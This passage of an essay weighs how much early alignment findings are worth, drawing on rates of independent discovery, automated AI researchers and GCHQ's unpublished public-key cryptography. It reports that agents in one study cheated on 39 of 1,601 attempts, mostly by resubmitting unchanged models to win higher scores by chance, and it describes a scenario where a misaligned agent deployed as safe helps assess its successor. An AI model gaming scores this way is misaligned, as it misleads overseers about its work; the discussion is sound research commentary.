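One reader who disputed Wentworth's claim about calculus doubted that more than about five people alive at the time could have found it. In this reader's view, only two people did because it took an unusual combination of talent, ambition and having noticed that there was something to find.

Five capable people would be enough to keep the wait fairly short. Suppose all five were equally likely to succeed, with the numbers from the example above. After the first one publishes, the other four have a combined rate of λ. When one of them follows a month later, three remain, and the rate falls to three-quarters of what it was. The expected further wait rises from 6.5 months to 8.7. If only three people had been capable at the start, it would be 13 months. If only two had been, nobody capable would remain, and the wait would last until somebody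 new had learned enough to try.

The number of people working towards the result therefore matters most, and it may be much smaller than the number who could have found it. The same reader makes this stronger claim about natural selection, saying that only Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace were working towards it. One piece of evidence for this is that nobody else published the idea in the year and a half between their joint publication and *On the Origin of Species*. That is weak evidence, because anyone who had read the joint publication knew that the idea had already been published.

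Wentworth's argument is stronger if problems differ greatly in how crowded they are. Suppose that 95% of problems are quiet, with a discovery rate of 0.2% a month, and 5% are crowded, with a rate of 20% a month. For a problem picked at random, there is a 93% chance that a year will pass without another group finding the result. If another group finds the result within the first month, there is an 83% chance that the problem is a crowded one, and the chance of another year without anyone else finding it falls to 24%. This is a fair reconstruction of why Wentworth would be surprised if nobody else had been close.

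Calculus may be a poor example of a short delay. Newton worked it out in the mid-1660s and Leibniz about ten years later. If that gap is any guide, a third mathematician might have needed another decade. By Wentworth's yardstick of ten years, Newton and Leibniz together may have done very well, even though Newton alone made little difference to when calculus became available.

Hill and Stein come close to counting third groups directly. Only 5.6% of their races involved three or more teams. In the rest, no third team had uploaded a structure by the time the winner's came out. The count would miss a team that was still some months from finishing, so others may have been fairly close. But it does show that two teams can finish without a third having done so, even in a field with well-defined problems and standard methods.

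Interpretability, the branch of alignment research that studies what happens inside models, may have even fewer people per question. One guess in an online discussion was that between 100 and 1,000 people worldwide do it as their day job, and there are many models, behaviours and methods for them to choose from. Suppose that 100 teams each pick one of 300 questions at random. A given team then has a 28% chance of sharing its question with at least one other. If two teams share a question, the chance that a third is also working on it is still 28%. Finding two teams on the same question is evidence of further rivals only if it changes our estimate of how popular the question was, and it doesn't when teams choose at random.

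Researchers read the same papers, so a surprising result draws many of them to the same question at once. A pair of papers on a topic that became fashionable three months ago therefore supports Wentworth's claim better than a pair on a topic that nobody was discussing. But the coincidence may add little evidence in the fashionable case, because we already had reason to think many people were working on the question.

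### How often other people rediscover a finding

All these calculations need a starting estimate of how often a finding has a rival discoverer. Lists of famous multiple discoveries can't provide one, because nobody compiled them from a complete set of discoveries. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to count multiple discoveries more systematically.

The earliest evidence is a survey from spring 1966, in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether someone else had ever published their results first. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, which makes the chance about 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist would need about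 forty projects to reach a 63% chance of it happening at least once, so the per-project and career figures are compatible.

Hill and Stein's figure is similar. In their data from 1999 to 2017, other teams scooped 2.9% of finished projects. Just under 5% of structures were in a race, counting the winners as well. Both figures leave out some of the closest finishes because Hill and Stein wanted a clear winner. They dropped races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, along with pairs that a journal published together in one issue. In alignment research, those might be the cases that people argue about.

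In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) counted technical terms, rather than results, that more than one paper introduced to the field in the same year. Clancy reports that 3,488 new terms reappeared in at least one later year, and that more than one paper had introduced 197 of them (5.6%). He thinks the true figure is nearer 2–3%, because some authors used the same new term in two papers.

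Painter and colleagues examined five terms that appeared every year after they were introduced. They judged 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these terms to be independent, mainly because the papers shared no authors and did not cite each other. But papers that introduce the same word can report different findings. Those that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009 include one on the lungs of rats and one on diet and metabolic disease in Samoan adults.

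Two other counts are far lower. *Idea twins* (Bikard 2020) describes an automatic method for listing simultaneous discoveries. According to Clancy, it looks for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers, which is a few hundredths of one percent. But it can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three articles that cite both. Clancy does not know how many papers qualify. If only one in a hundred does, the rate would be nearly 4%.

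The lowest count comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first, and the patent office decided between rivals in a proceeding called an interference. Clancy cites data on 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every decision involved a simultaneous invention, they would amount to about 0.02% of successful applications.

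Clancy uses 2–3% as a plausible figure for papers and asks what it implies about later rediscovery. Suppose a project takes a year, and a researcher who drops it leaves behind a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else will publish the idea. The chance that nobody does so in 20 years is then

> 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

On these numbers, a typical abandoned finding would more likely than not still be missing 20 years later. If the 2–3% covers a two-year project, the probability that nobody has rediscovered it by then rises to 74–82%.

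But Clancy's calculation may also underestimate the chance of rediscovery. Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only the time between upload and release, usually two to six months. If the same risk of rediscovery recurs every six months, the chance of no rediscovery in 20 years falls to about 31%. If it recurs every two months, the chance falls to about 3%. Neither figure is very reliable, because teams often start on a protein when it first becomes feasible, so the risk may be higher around the time of completion than in other years. The same count of multiples is therefore compatible with very different views of how replaceable a typical discovery is.

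Clancy points out that the calculation also relies on two weak assumptions, that the yearly chance stays constant and that it is the same for every idea. The second is clearly false. In Hill and Stein's data, structures in a race received about 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. For projects comparable to a top-journal paper, the chance of losing to another team was 8.1% rather than 2.9%. In related work by the same economists, which Clancy cites, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

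If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the odds that nobody finds it in 20 years are only

> 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Clancy concludes that ideas which look important in advance usually have other potential discoverers. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only later may not, since few people were looking for them. This is more favourable to Wentworth than the 2–3% figure suggests, at least for the famous discoveries he has in mind. It still falls short of the premise, because even at a 10% chance each year, the average wait for the next discoverer is ten years.

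Some evidence comes from periods when one scientific community lost access to another's findings. The First World War split scientists into two camps that could barely read each other's journals. Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that the camps' research topics moved further apart each year of the war. If both sides had been about to make the same discoveries, their topics should have stayed closer together. Soviet and American mathematicians also worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases are suggestive, but isolation also changes what people choose to work on. Clancy also notes that total American output in mathematics changed little once Soviet work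 became available, which may mean that the most important ideas had already reached the other side or been found on both.

### Applying these rates to alignment research

None of these counts comes from alignment research, and some of the differences are large enough to change the answer.

The number of recorded simultaneous discoveries depends partly on how long results stay private. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, 80% said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication, so two teams can both finish without knowing about each other. Many alignment researchers post results within days, and a rival who reads the post may drop the project before there is anything to record. If other groups would reach a finding at a rate of 10% a month, about 33% of findings would acquire a finished rival during four months of privacy, and about 5% would during two weeks.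 The field with the longer delay would appear to have nearly seven times as many simultaneous discoveries, even though the underlying rate of discovery is the same.

Abandoned projects make the comparison harder. Hill and Stein could count the scooped projects that never reached a journal, about 15% of the total, because the archive releases unpublished structures after a year. Alignment has no such archive. Researchers may also abandon projects unnecessarily because they overestimate the penalty for being scooped. The structural biologists in the survey expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winning paper, but the actual difference was 21%. An alignment researcher with similar fears might give up a nearly finished project, and then nobody would learn that the first group had a rival.

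Alignment projects are also often shorter. A structural biologist typically spends a year or two between collecting data and uploading a structure, while an experiment on a small language model may take weeks. If the risk of being scooped is 2.5% per project and each project takes three months, the yearly risk is nearly 10%, about the level that Clancy considers for important ideas. For the average wait until someone else made the finding to be one year, the risk would have to be much higher, about 8% a month.

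The rate at which others would find the result is probably also rising, as more people enter the field and AI systems make experiments cheaper. If it starts at 1% a month and stays there, the chance that somebody has found the result reaches 50% after 69 months. If the rate doubles every year, this takes 28 months. The rate can change more abruptly when a new prerequisite becomes available. For the unclonable-encryption problem, an average rate over several years would be wrong both for the years before GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and for the weeks after it.

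A protein has one structure, and researchers can use the archive to measure how similar two proteins are. Hill and Stein chose the field for this reason, and contrast it with economics, where two papers on the same question may differ in method and setting. Alignment is more like economics, so a count of simultaneous discoveries would depend heavily on whether a pair like the June 2025 papers on emergent misalignment counts as one finding or two.

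If those papers do count as one finding, we should count from about four months earlier, when Betley's paper appeared. With the invented values a = 2 and b = 12 months, and with both groups counted as arrivals, the expected wait for another group is 16/3, or a little over five months from June. With b = 120, it is 124/3, or nearly three and a half years. The shorter wait seems more plausible, because several other groups have since published on emergent misalignment and the question was evidently attracting people. But those groups had the June papers to build on, so their interest doesn't show that they would have found the directions by themselves.

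## What a few months are worth

If the researcher's forum post did bring the detection method forward by three weeks, the value of those weeks depends on what people did with the method during them and whether later work started sooner because of it. Premise 4, that getting a result months earlier adds little to its value, is close to right for some kinds of alignment findings and badly wrong for others.

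### A steady benefit

The simplest assumption is that a finding does the same amount of good every month, from the day it appears until something better replaces it:

> value of a speed-up = benefit per month × delay avoided

If people would use the finding for ten years, and its replacement would arrive on the same date either way, a one-month delay loses 1/120 of the finding's value, or 0.8%. On this model, the invented figures of 100 units for 3 March and 98 for 24 March imply a useful life of about three years.

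The model suits improvements to AI products that people already use. A training method that makes a chatbot less inclined to flatter its users does about as much good in one month as in the next, so a company that gets the method a month late loses only one month of that benefit.

Few methods in a fast-moving field last ten years. If a better method comes along after six months, a one-month delay loses 17% of the finding's value, although 17% of a small total may still be small. Use also tends to build up slowly, because people have to read about a method, test it and write software for it. A late start therefore removes a month from the end of the method's life, when use is highest. If use rises in a straight line from zero over ten years, a one-month delay loses 1.7% of the total, about twice as much as with even use.

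### A chain of discoveries

A reader who replied to Wentworth's question about highly counterfactual discoveries gave an example in which a short speed-up is worth far more. In the example, the world makes one important discovery a year, the discoveries have to come in order, and each is worth $1 billion a year. If somebody makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, every later one also comes a year sooner. The world then has one more discovery than it otherwise would, and gains an extra $1 billion every year for as long as the chain continues.

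By the same arithmetic, a speed-up of one month is worth about $83 million a year. If only the first discovery came a month early and the rest kept their dates, there would be a one-time gain of $83 million. Delays also add up. If each of 24 successive steps comes a month late, the field ends up two years behind, even though each loss seems small when assessed on its own.

All this holds only if the early step was the bottleneck, the thing that later work was waiting for. When the next step needs both A and B, it cannot begin until the later of the two arrives:

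> earliest start = max(date of A, date of B)

Suppose the next step after the detection method is to monitor a commercial model for concealment, and that this also requires software that will not be ready until June. Then it makes no difference whether the method appeared on 3 March or 24 March. If the software was ready in January, the earlier date would let monitoring start three weeks sooner.

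Betley's paper on emergent misalignment was probably a bottleneck for the two groups that reported directions in June 2025, since both needed it and both finished within four months of its release. It is less clear that anyone was waiting for the June papers. Vetter and colleagues' tests on four open models built on those papers but came out in 2026, so something else, perhaps staff or computing time, may have been the constraint for much of the interval.

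Alignment research as a whole may be limited by a shortage of researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, when a finding opens up one more direction, that direction will mostly have to wait until researchers are free to pursue it. A finding that saves researchers time can lead to many other results sooner.

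### A deadline

Some findings count only if they are ready when somebody makes a decision. A company settles the data and methods for a training run, or decides that a model is safe enough to release, and a result that arrives the next day has to wait for the next occasion. If the company settles a run every four months, and the finding's date has nothing to do with that schedule, the chance that a one-month delay makes it miss a run is

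> delay / time between runs = 1/4

The chance is about 17% for a three-week delay. The company also needs time to test a new method, which makes the cut-off earlier but doesn't change that chance.

Inoculation prompting fits this model because the instruction has to be in the training examples. The OpenAI team's early warning of emergent misalignment also fits, because it is most useful while a developer can still change the data.

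The interval between cut-offs may be shorter than four months. On 19 November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both came within about eleven weeks of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If every release had its own cut-off, a one-month delay would miss a cut-off about 40% of the time. But successive versions may share most of their training, so the cut-offs for some methods are probably further apart.

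On average, the risk of missing a training run need not be worse than losing 0.8% of a finding's value. A method that misses one run can be used in the next, so only one model's benefit is lost. A one-in-four chance of losing four months' benefit is the same average loss as losing one month's benefit for certain.

A speed-up is worth more than average when it affects an unusually important decision, or one that nobody can undo. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of decisions that could be like this. It models AI development as a series of agents. Each agent helps human researchers assess whether its successor is safe, and if the assessment is good enough, the successor is put to work, which includes helping to assess the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people could miss errors in an assessment and deploy a misaligned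 agent, believing it to be safe. A test that would expose the error is worth a great deal the week before that decision, but it may be worth much less afterwards, because the misaligned agent is by then helping to assess its successor.

With a deadline, the value of the researcher's three weeks is all or nothing. If a developer that needed her method finalized the plan for its training run on 15 March, it could use the method only because of those three weeks, but if it finalized the plan on 1 April, it would have had the method anyway. Outsiders rarely know the date, so they can only estimate the probability that the three weeks mattered.

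### When earlier is no better, or is worse

Publishing a finding early has no value if nobody uses it in the meantime. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until several botanists rediscovered them in 1900. If he had published five years later, genetics would probably have developed on much the same schedule. If every developer ignored the researcher's post until the company published its own paper, her three-week lead was worth nothing under any of the three models.

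A speed-up can also bring the deadline forward. If a finding helps companies build more capable systems as well as safer ones, the decisions it was meant to inform arrive sooner:

> time gained = months by which the finding comes earlier − months by which the decision comes earlier

If a finding speeds up capabilities as much as it speeds up safety research, the gain is zero, and if it speeds up capabilities more, it does harm. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends building tools that automate safety research but warns that several of its proposals could also speed up work on capabilities. This matters less when a finding brings a steady benefit. A month with a chatbot that flatters users less is still worth having, even if the next model also comes a month sooner.

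Other people may use the finding for purposes its discoverers would reject. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* warns of deliberate misuse of alignment methods, although it argues against halting the research. A method found earlier also reaches censors earlier. If the finding is wrong, people start relying on it sooner, so a detector that misses most concealment would give its users three extra weeks of misplaced confidence.

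### How the first version shapes what follows

In the replies to *Leading The Parade*, one reader objected that Wentworth had left out a large part of the impact of being first. Suppose several engine designs would do equally well at the start. People gain experience with whichever one they adopt first, which makes it the better choice for everyone later. Economists call this path dependence. The reader wondered whether electric cars could have taken off before petrol ones, and pointed out that plenty of substances other than lead raise the octane of fuel. Under path dependence, a lead of a few weeks can have effects that last for decades. Another reply agreed that this ought to be possible and asked for a historical case of somebody doing it on purpose.

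Alignment research has at least small examples of early papers setting conventions, such as Betley's term "emergent misalignment", which later papers use. Even a poor shared name probably does little harm. Benchmarks are harder to replace. Once a dozen papers have reported scores on one, the next group needs to use it to show that its method is better, even if a rival team released a more realistic benchmark three weeks after the first.

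In such cases, the first group's counterfactual value depends on how the field develops with its version, compared with how it would have developed with the rival's. If the rival's benchmark was better, the first group may have left the field worse off by being early. Subtracting a few weeks of use gives the wrong answer, because the length of the gap doesn't show how large the difference is or which way it goes.

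### Automated researchers and shorter timelines

Recent AI progress affects the value of being early in two opposite ways. If the most important decisions about AI come sooner, each month is a larger share of the time left to prepare for them. But if AI systems can do the research, a finding that one group misses may soon come from somewhere else.

On the first effect, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies expect that, between 2027 and 2028, AI agents will be developing their own successors without human involvement. This is a forecast from companies that are trying to automate their research.

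Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the second effect in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They first released the work in August under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each, they picked a small open model and asked AI agents to train it to behave better.

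Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and post the score where the others could read it. On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was

> share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

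The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves even one of them unimproved. They never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and in nearly every comparison they also appeared in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

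Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. They add that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

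Even so, the results suggest that the delay can be very short for a problem that already has good benchmarks. Someone with this set-up could search for an alternative method in two days, so most of the delay would be the time before anybody decided to try. At the $4 an hour per agent that Chen and colleagues report, running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the processors.

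However, the agents need a benchmark to aim at, and new or rare failures have none. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so testing each fix would take far longer than half an hour. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Progress is uneven on ordinary research tasks as well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to argue that the slow parts of a project limit how much faster the whole can go. If agents do eight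 months of a rival's ten-month project ten times as fast, the project still takes 2.8 months.

To combine the two effects, suppose the value of a speed-up is proportional to the time it saves divided by the time left before some decisive event.

| Delay avoided | Ten years left | Two years left |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5% | 25% |
| One month | 0.8% | 4% |

If timelines shrink from ten years to two while automation cuts the delay from six months to one, the value of being early falls only from 5% to 4%. If the delay stays at six months, the value rises from 5% to 25%. Shorter timelines therefore favour early work mainly where AI systems are of little help.

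### Work that could wait for better AI systems

Some writers conclude that people should put off whatever AI systems will soon do quickly. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that it is often better to finish ten small projects in six months, and then a big one in two more months with agents' help, than to spend seven months on the big one now. The post makes an exception for big projects that other projects depend on, and warns that fitting agents into real work takes time. It cites a rough and fairly optimistic estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that one year of AI systems that triple the pace of progress and another of systems that multiply it by ten might add six years' worth of progress, after losses of about half.

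If six extra years of progress are coming, one month's worth of today's work looks like little more than 1% of it. The 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions whether the two simply add up. If AI agents do the research but people have to direct and judge it, human understanding may multiply what the agents produce. Suppose people have done 24 months' worth of work when the agents arrive, and the agents contribute another 240. One more month of human work would raise the total by 0.4% if the contributions add, and by 4% if they multiply. One commenter doubted that human expertise would hold agents back for long, and expected safe ways of overseeing them to matter more. On that view, early work on oversight is still valuable, while early expertise in a particular problem is less so.

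*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research out of ten for how easy they are to automate, based on factors such as how easy it is to tell a good result from a bad one. Safety averaged 5.2 and capabilities 6.5, with alignment theory lowest at 4.0. The scores came from about a week's work and combined the author's judgement with that of several chatbots, so the ranking is tentative. The post recommends that people concentrate on conceptual thinking now and leave heavy engineering until later. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to become good at running alignment experiments, but groups benchmark design with the conceptual work. If he is right, a month's lead on a good benchmark could be worth more than a month's lead on a method that scores well on it,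 because agents cannot start searching for such methods without the benchmark.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a different reason to wait. Safeguards developed now for distant risks may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary, and safeguards are easier to design once people know how the dangerous capability arises. This argument assumes that safety research speeds up along with everything else. One interpretability researcher suspected that now was the wrong time for their own experiments, but also saw reasons to continue, since it is hard to develop concepts without doing some experiments and nobody can forecast very well what AI systems will automate first.

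Unfinished work might also guide the AI systems that take over the research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can direct these systems towards a half-developed theory instead of relying more on the systems' own judgement. Critics replied that the time might be better spent on today's systems, and that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that an early publication can influence what automated researchers try first, at least on problems with benchmarks. The team started 30 runs from a human-written idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same survey of published research. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.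 The agents also stayed close to what they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used one established family of training methods. But on two other failures, the agents switched to a different kind of training when it worked better.

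## When a laboratory had the result first but had not published it

A survey of published research leaves out results that laboratories have kept to themselves. Suppose the company in the invented case had the detection method working in November, four months before the researcher's post, and never meant to publish it. The company would then have unpublished precedence, meaning it got the result first but did not publish it. If an employee mentioned this to the researcher in April, she might conclude that she had spent five months on something already known.

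The November date settles who knew first. The value of her post depends on two other things, namely who could use the method and when they would otherwise have learned of it:

> value of the post = sum, over everyone who can use the method, of (benefit per month × months by which the post brings it forward for them)

Suppose the method is worth 10 units a month to the company, 4 a month to each of two other developers, and 2 a month to university and independent groups combined. The company gains nothing from the post because it already had the method. If everyone else would have waited another year for it, they gain (4 + 4 + 2) × 12 = 120 units. They would gain the same amount if the company had found the method in 2020.

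The zero for the company may be too low. Often only one team at a company knows about a result. The people who train the models may never have heard of it, or may take it more seriously once an outsider gets the same answer. The 120 could be too high, because if only the company's models are capable enough to conceal anything, nobody else has much use for the method yet.

### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1997

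Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, for instance by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver makes one key public, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the information needed to decrypt it.

James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed public-key encryption, which he called "non-secret encryption", in an internal report in January 1970. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) recounts that Ellis took the idea from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could drown it in noise. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver, who had added the noise, could subtract it. Ellis showed that something similar was possible in principle for written messages,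 but he had no practical way to do it.

His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, has the receiver pick two prime numbers, P and Q, and send their product N to the sender. The sender turns each number C in the message into

> D = Cᴺ mod N

which is the remainder when Cᴺ is divided by N. With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver can get back to 2 by raising 18 to the 11th power and again taking the remainder, but working out that 11 requires knowing the two primes. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way for an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer to recover them from N.

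Two months later, Malcolm Williamson described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). GCHQ also credits him with an early version of what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two people each raise a public number to a secret power, swap the remainders and arrive at the same key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, published the idea of public-key cryptography and their key exchange in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with the RSA cipher, which is the same as Cocks's except that the sender raises the message to a separately chosen power instead of to N. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it released the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

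GCHQ therefore had the idea about six years before the public did. Only its staff could use it during that time, and they used it little, partly because the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the time. If nobody outside GCHQ had found it, the public would have waited until at least 1997, and probably longer, because any student could already look up the idea by the time the agency disclosed it. Ellis explains the silence in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* by saying that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it, unlike most scientific work, which becomes valuable when others read it.

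The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* acknowledges that the public work became the basis of most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet. Companies built those systems from papers they could read. GCHQ's unpublished notes didn't help them, so the fact that GCHQ had the result first does not diminish what Diffie and Hellman gave the public.

Ralph Merkle's work does reduce Diffie and Hellman's counterfactual value. As a student at Berkeley in 1974, he devised a cruder way for two strangers to agree on a key in public, and he published it in 1978. If he would have done so without them, they brought the basic idea forward by about two years, not 21. Anyone estimating their counterfactual value should therefore spend more time on Merkle than on GCHQ.

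The secret work is still evidence about how hard the idea was to find. Three independent discoveries in about six years suggest a fairly high discovery rate. But a discoverer who keeps quiet doesn't shorten anyone else's wait. If other groups reach a result at a rate of λ a month and a share q of them publish promptly, then

> expected wait for a public report = 1 / (λq)

At the earlier rate of one-sixth a month, the next discovery is six months away on average. If only half of the discoverers publish, the next public report is 12 months away on average. A company that already has the result may also release it. If the chance of that is one in 24 each month, the expected wait for a public report falls to 1 / (1/12 + 1/24), or eight months.

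### Why results stay unpublished, and for how long

The chance that a laboratory will release a private result depends a great deal on why it is private. Sometimes the work is unfinished. A team may have seen an effect in one training run and still need to rule out a bug, in which case publication is probably a few months away. An outsider who publishes first is then likely to speed up the finding's release only slightly, although the laboratory did not quite have the result either.

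Results wait much longer when publishing them is a low priority. The researcher who ran the experiment moves to another project, and nobody has a week to write it up. The remarks by OpenAI's alignment team about its unpublished work are first-hand evidence of such a backlog, but the team named no finding and gave no date, so the remarks could not show that OpenAI had a particular outsider's result first. An informal outlet makes release more likely because it takes less work. An outside paper can also make release more likely, since posting "we saw this too, and here are our numbers" is much quicker than writing a paper from scratch.

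A company that keeps a result secret for its commercial value has no reason to set a publication date. If a training method makes its model both safer and more pleasant to use, the company benefits for as long as its rivals lack the method. The method usually stays secret until somebody else publishes it or an employee changes jobs. An independent researcher who finds and publishes the same method may therefore greatly benefit the rivals' users.

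Safety concerns can make it a bad idea for anyone to publish. If a company has found a reliable way around its own model's safeguards, it has good reason to keep quiet until it has a fix. By convention in computer security, someone who finds a flaw often gives the software's maker around 90 days to fix it before publishing. A weakness that nobody knows how to fix might stay private for years. If an outsider publishes it first, others learn of it sooner, but that may help attackers more than defenders. In that case, the company's earlier discovery is still irrelevant to the value of the outsider's paper, but its reason for keeping quiet matters a lot.

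Outsiders usually don't know the reason, but they can learn something from how long the result has been private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's new internal results are on their way to publication, with an average wait of four months, and half are on the shelf, with an average wait of five years. Each kind has a constant monthly chance of release. The expected wait for a new result is 32 months. After a year without publication, the chance that the result is on the shelf is

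> 0.5e^(−12/60) / (0.5e^(−12/60) + 0.5e^(−12/4)) ≈ 94%

and the expected further wait is 57 months. A remark like "we've known that for a year" therefore ought to encourage the outsider. The longer the company has had the result without publishing it, the less reason there is to think that it was about to. Anyone who had learned in 1980 that GCHQ had been keeping public-key cryptography to itself for ten years would have been wrong to expect an announcement soon, as it took another 17.

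### What would support a claim to have been first

People at a laboratory can easily say that they had a result earlier, and they may be right. The GCHQ case illustrates what makes such a claim convincing. Cocks's note is dated 20 November 1973 and contains the whole method, so a reader can check that it works and compare it with RSA. Later summaries are less exact. The Department of Defense's account of Diffie's career places all of the GCHQ work in 1973, although Ellis wrote his first report in January 1970 and Williamson dated his note January 1974.

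The GCHQ notes are limited as evidence because the agency wrote them, kept them and had an interest in the outcome. An editors' note in an online copy of Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, points readers to doubts about the agency's account raised by Ross Anderson, a computer-security researcher at Cambridge. GCHQ strengthened its case slowly. Its director, Robert Hannigan, released two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT in 2016 (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*). The best support for the agency's account may be that Diffie, who had as much to lose as anyone, accepted the claim of parallel invention.

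For an alignment result, the equivalent of Cocks's note would be an internal write-up that gives the method, the models and the measurements. Code history also helps, but Git, which most researchers use to track changes to code, takes its dates from the author's computer, and the author can set them to anything. An outside hosting service's log of when the files arrived is more reliable. So is a draft sent to people at other institutions, because the recipients can produce their copies.

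A group can also create the evidence in advance without giving the result away. It uses a hash function to turn the write-up into a short string of characters, then posts the string. When the group later releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file existed when the string was posted. Similarly, in 1676 Newton sent Leibniz a statement about his calculus as a scrambled list of letters. However, a group could cheat by posting strings for ten contradictory findings and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right.

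Evidence that a laboratory had a result first also has to be about the result, not just the topic. Anthropic's team had presumably begun its sparse autoencoder work before Cunningham and colleagues published theirs in September 2023, but a project's start date doesn't show what anyone knew then. An old experiment's log may contain the crucial numbers even though nobody noticed them, and people's memories of what they understood at the time are even weaker evidence.

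### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

In a recent dispute in biology, an outside group says it made a discovery before an AI company did but had not published it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), posted on 23 September, credits the company's Claude model with finding a new system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA units of about 200 letters each. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

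Anthropic says that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours with only high-level direction from its scientists. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude reads the DNA directly and recognises the unusual repeats.

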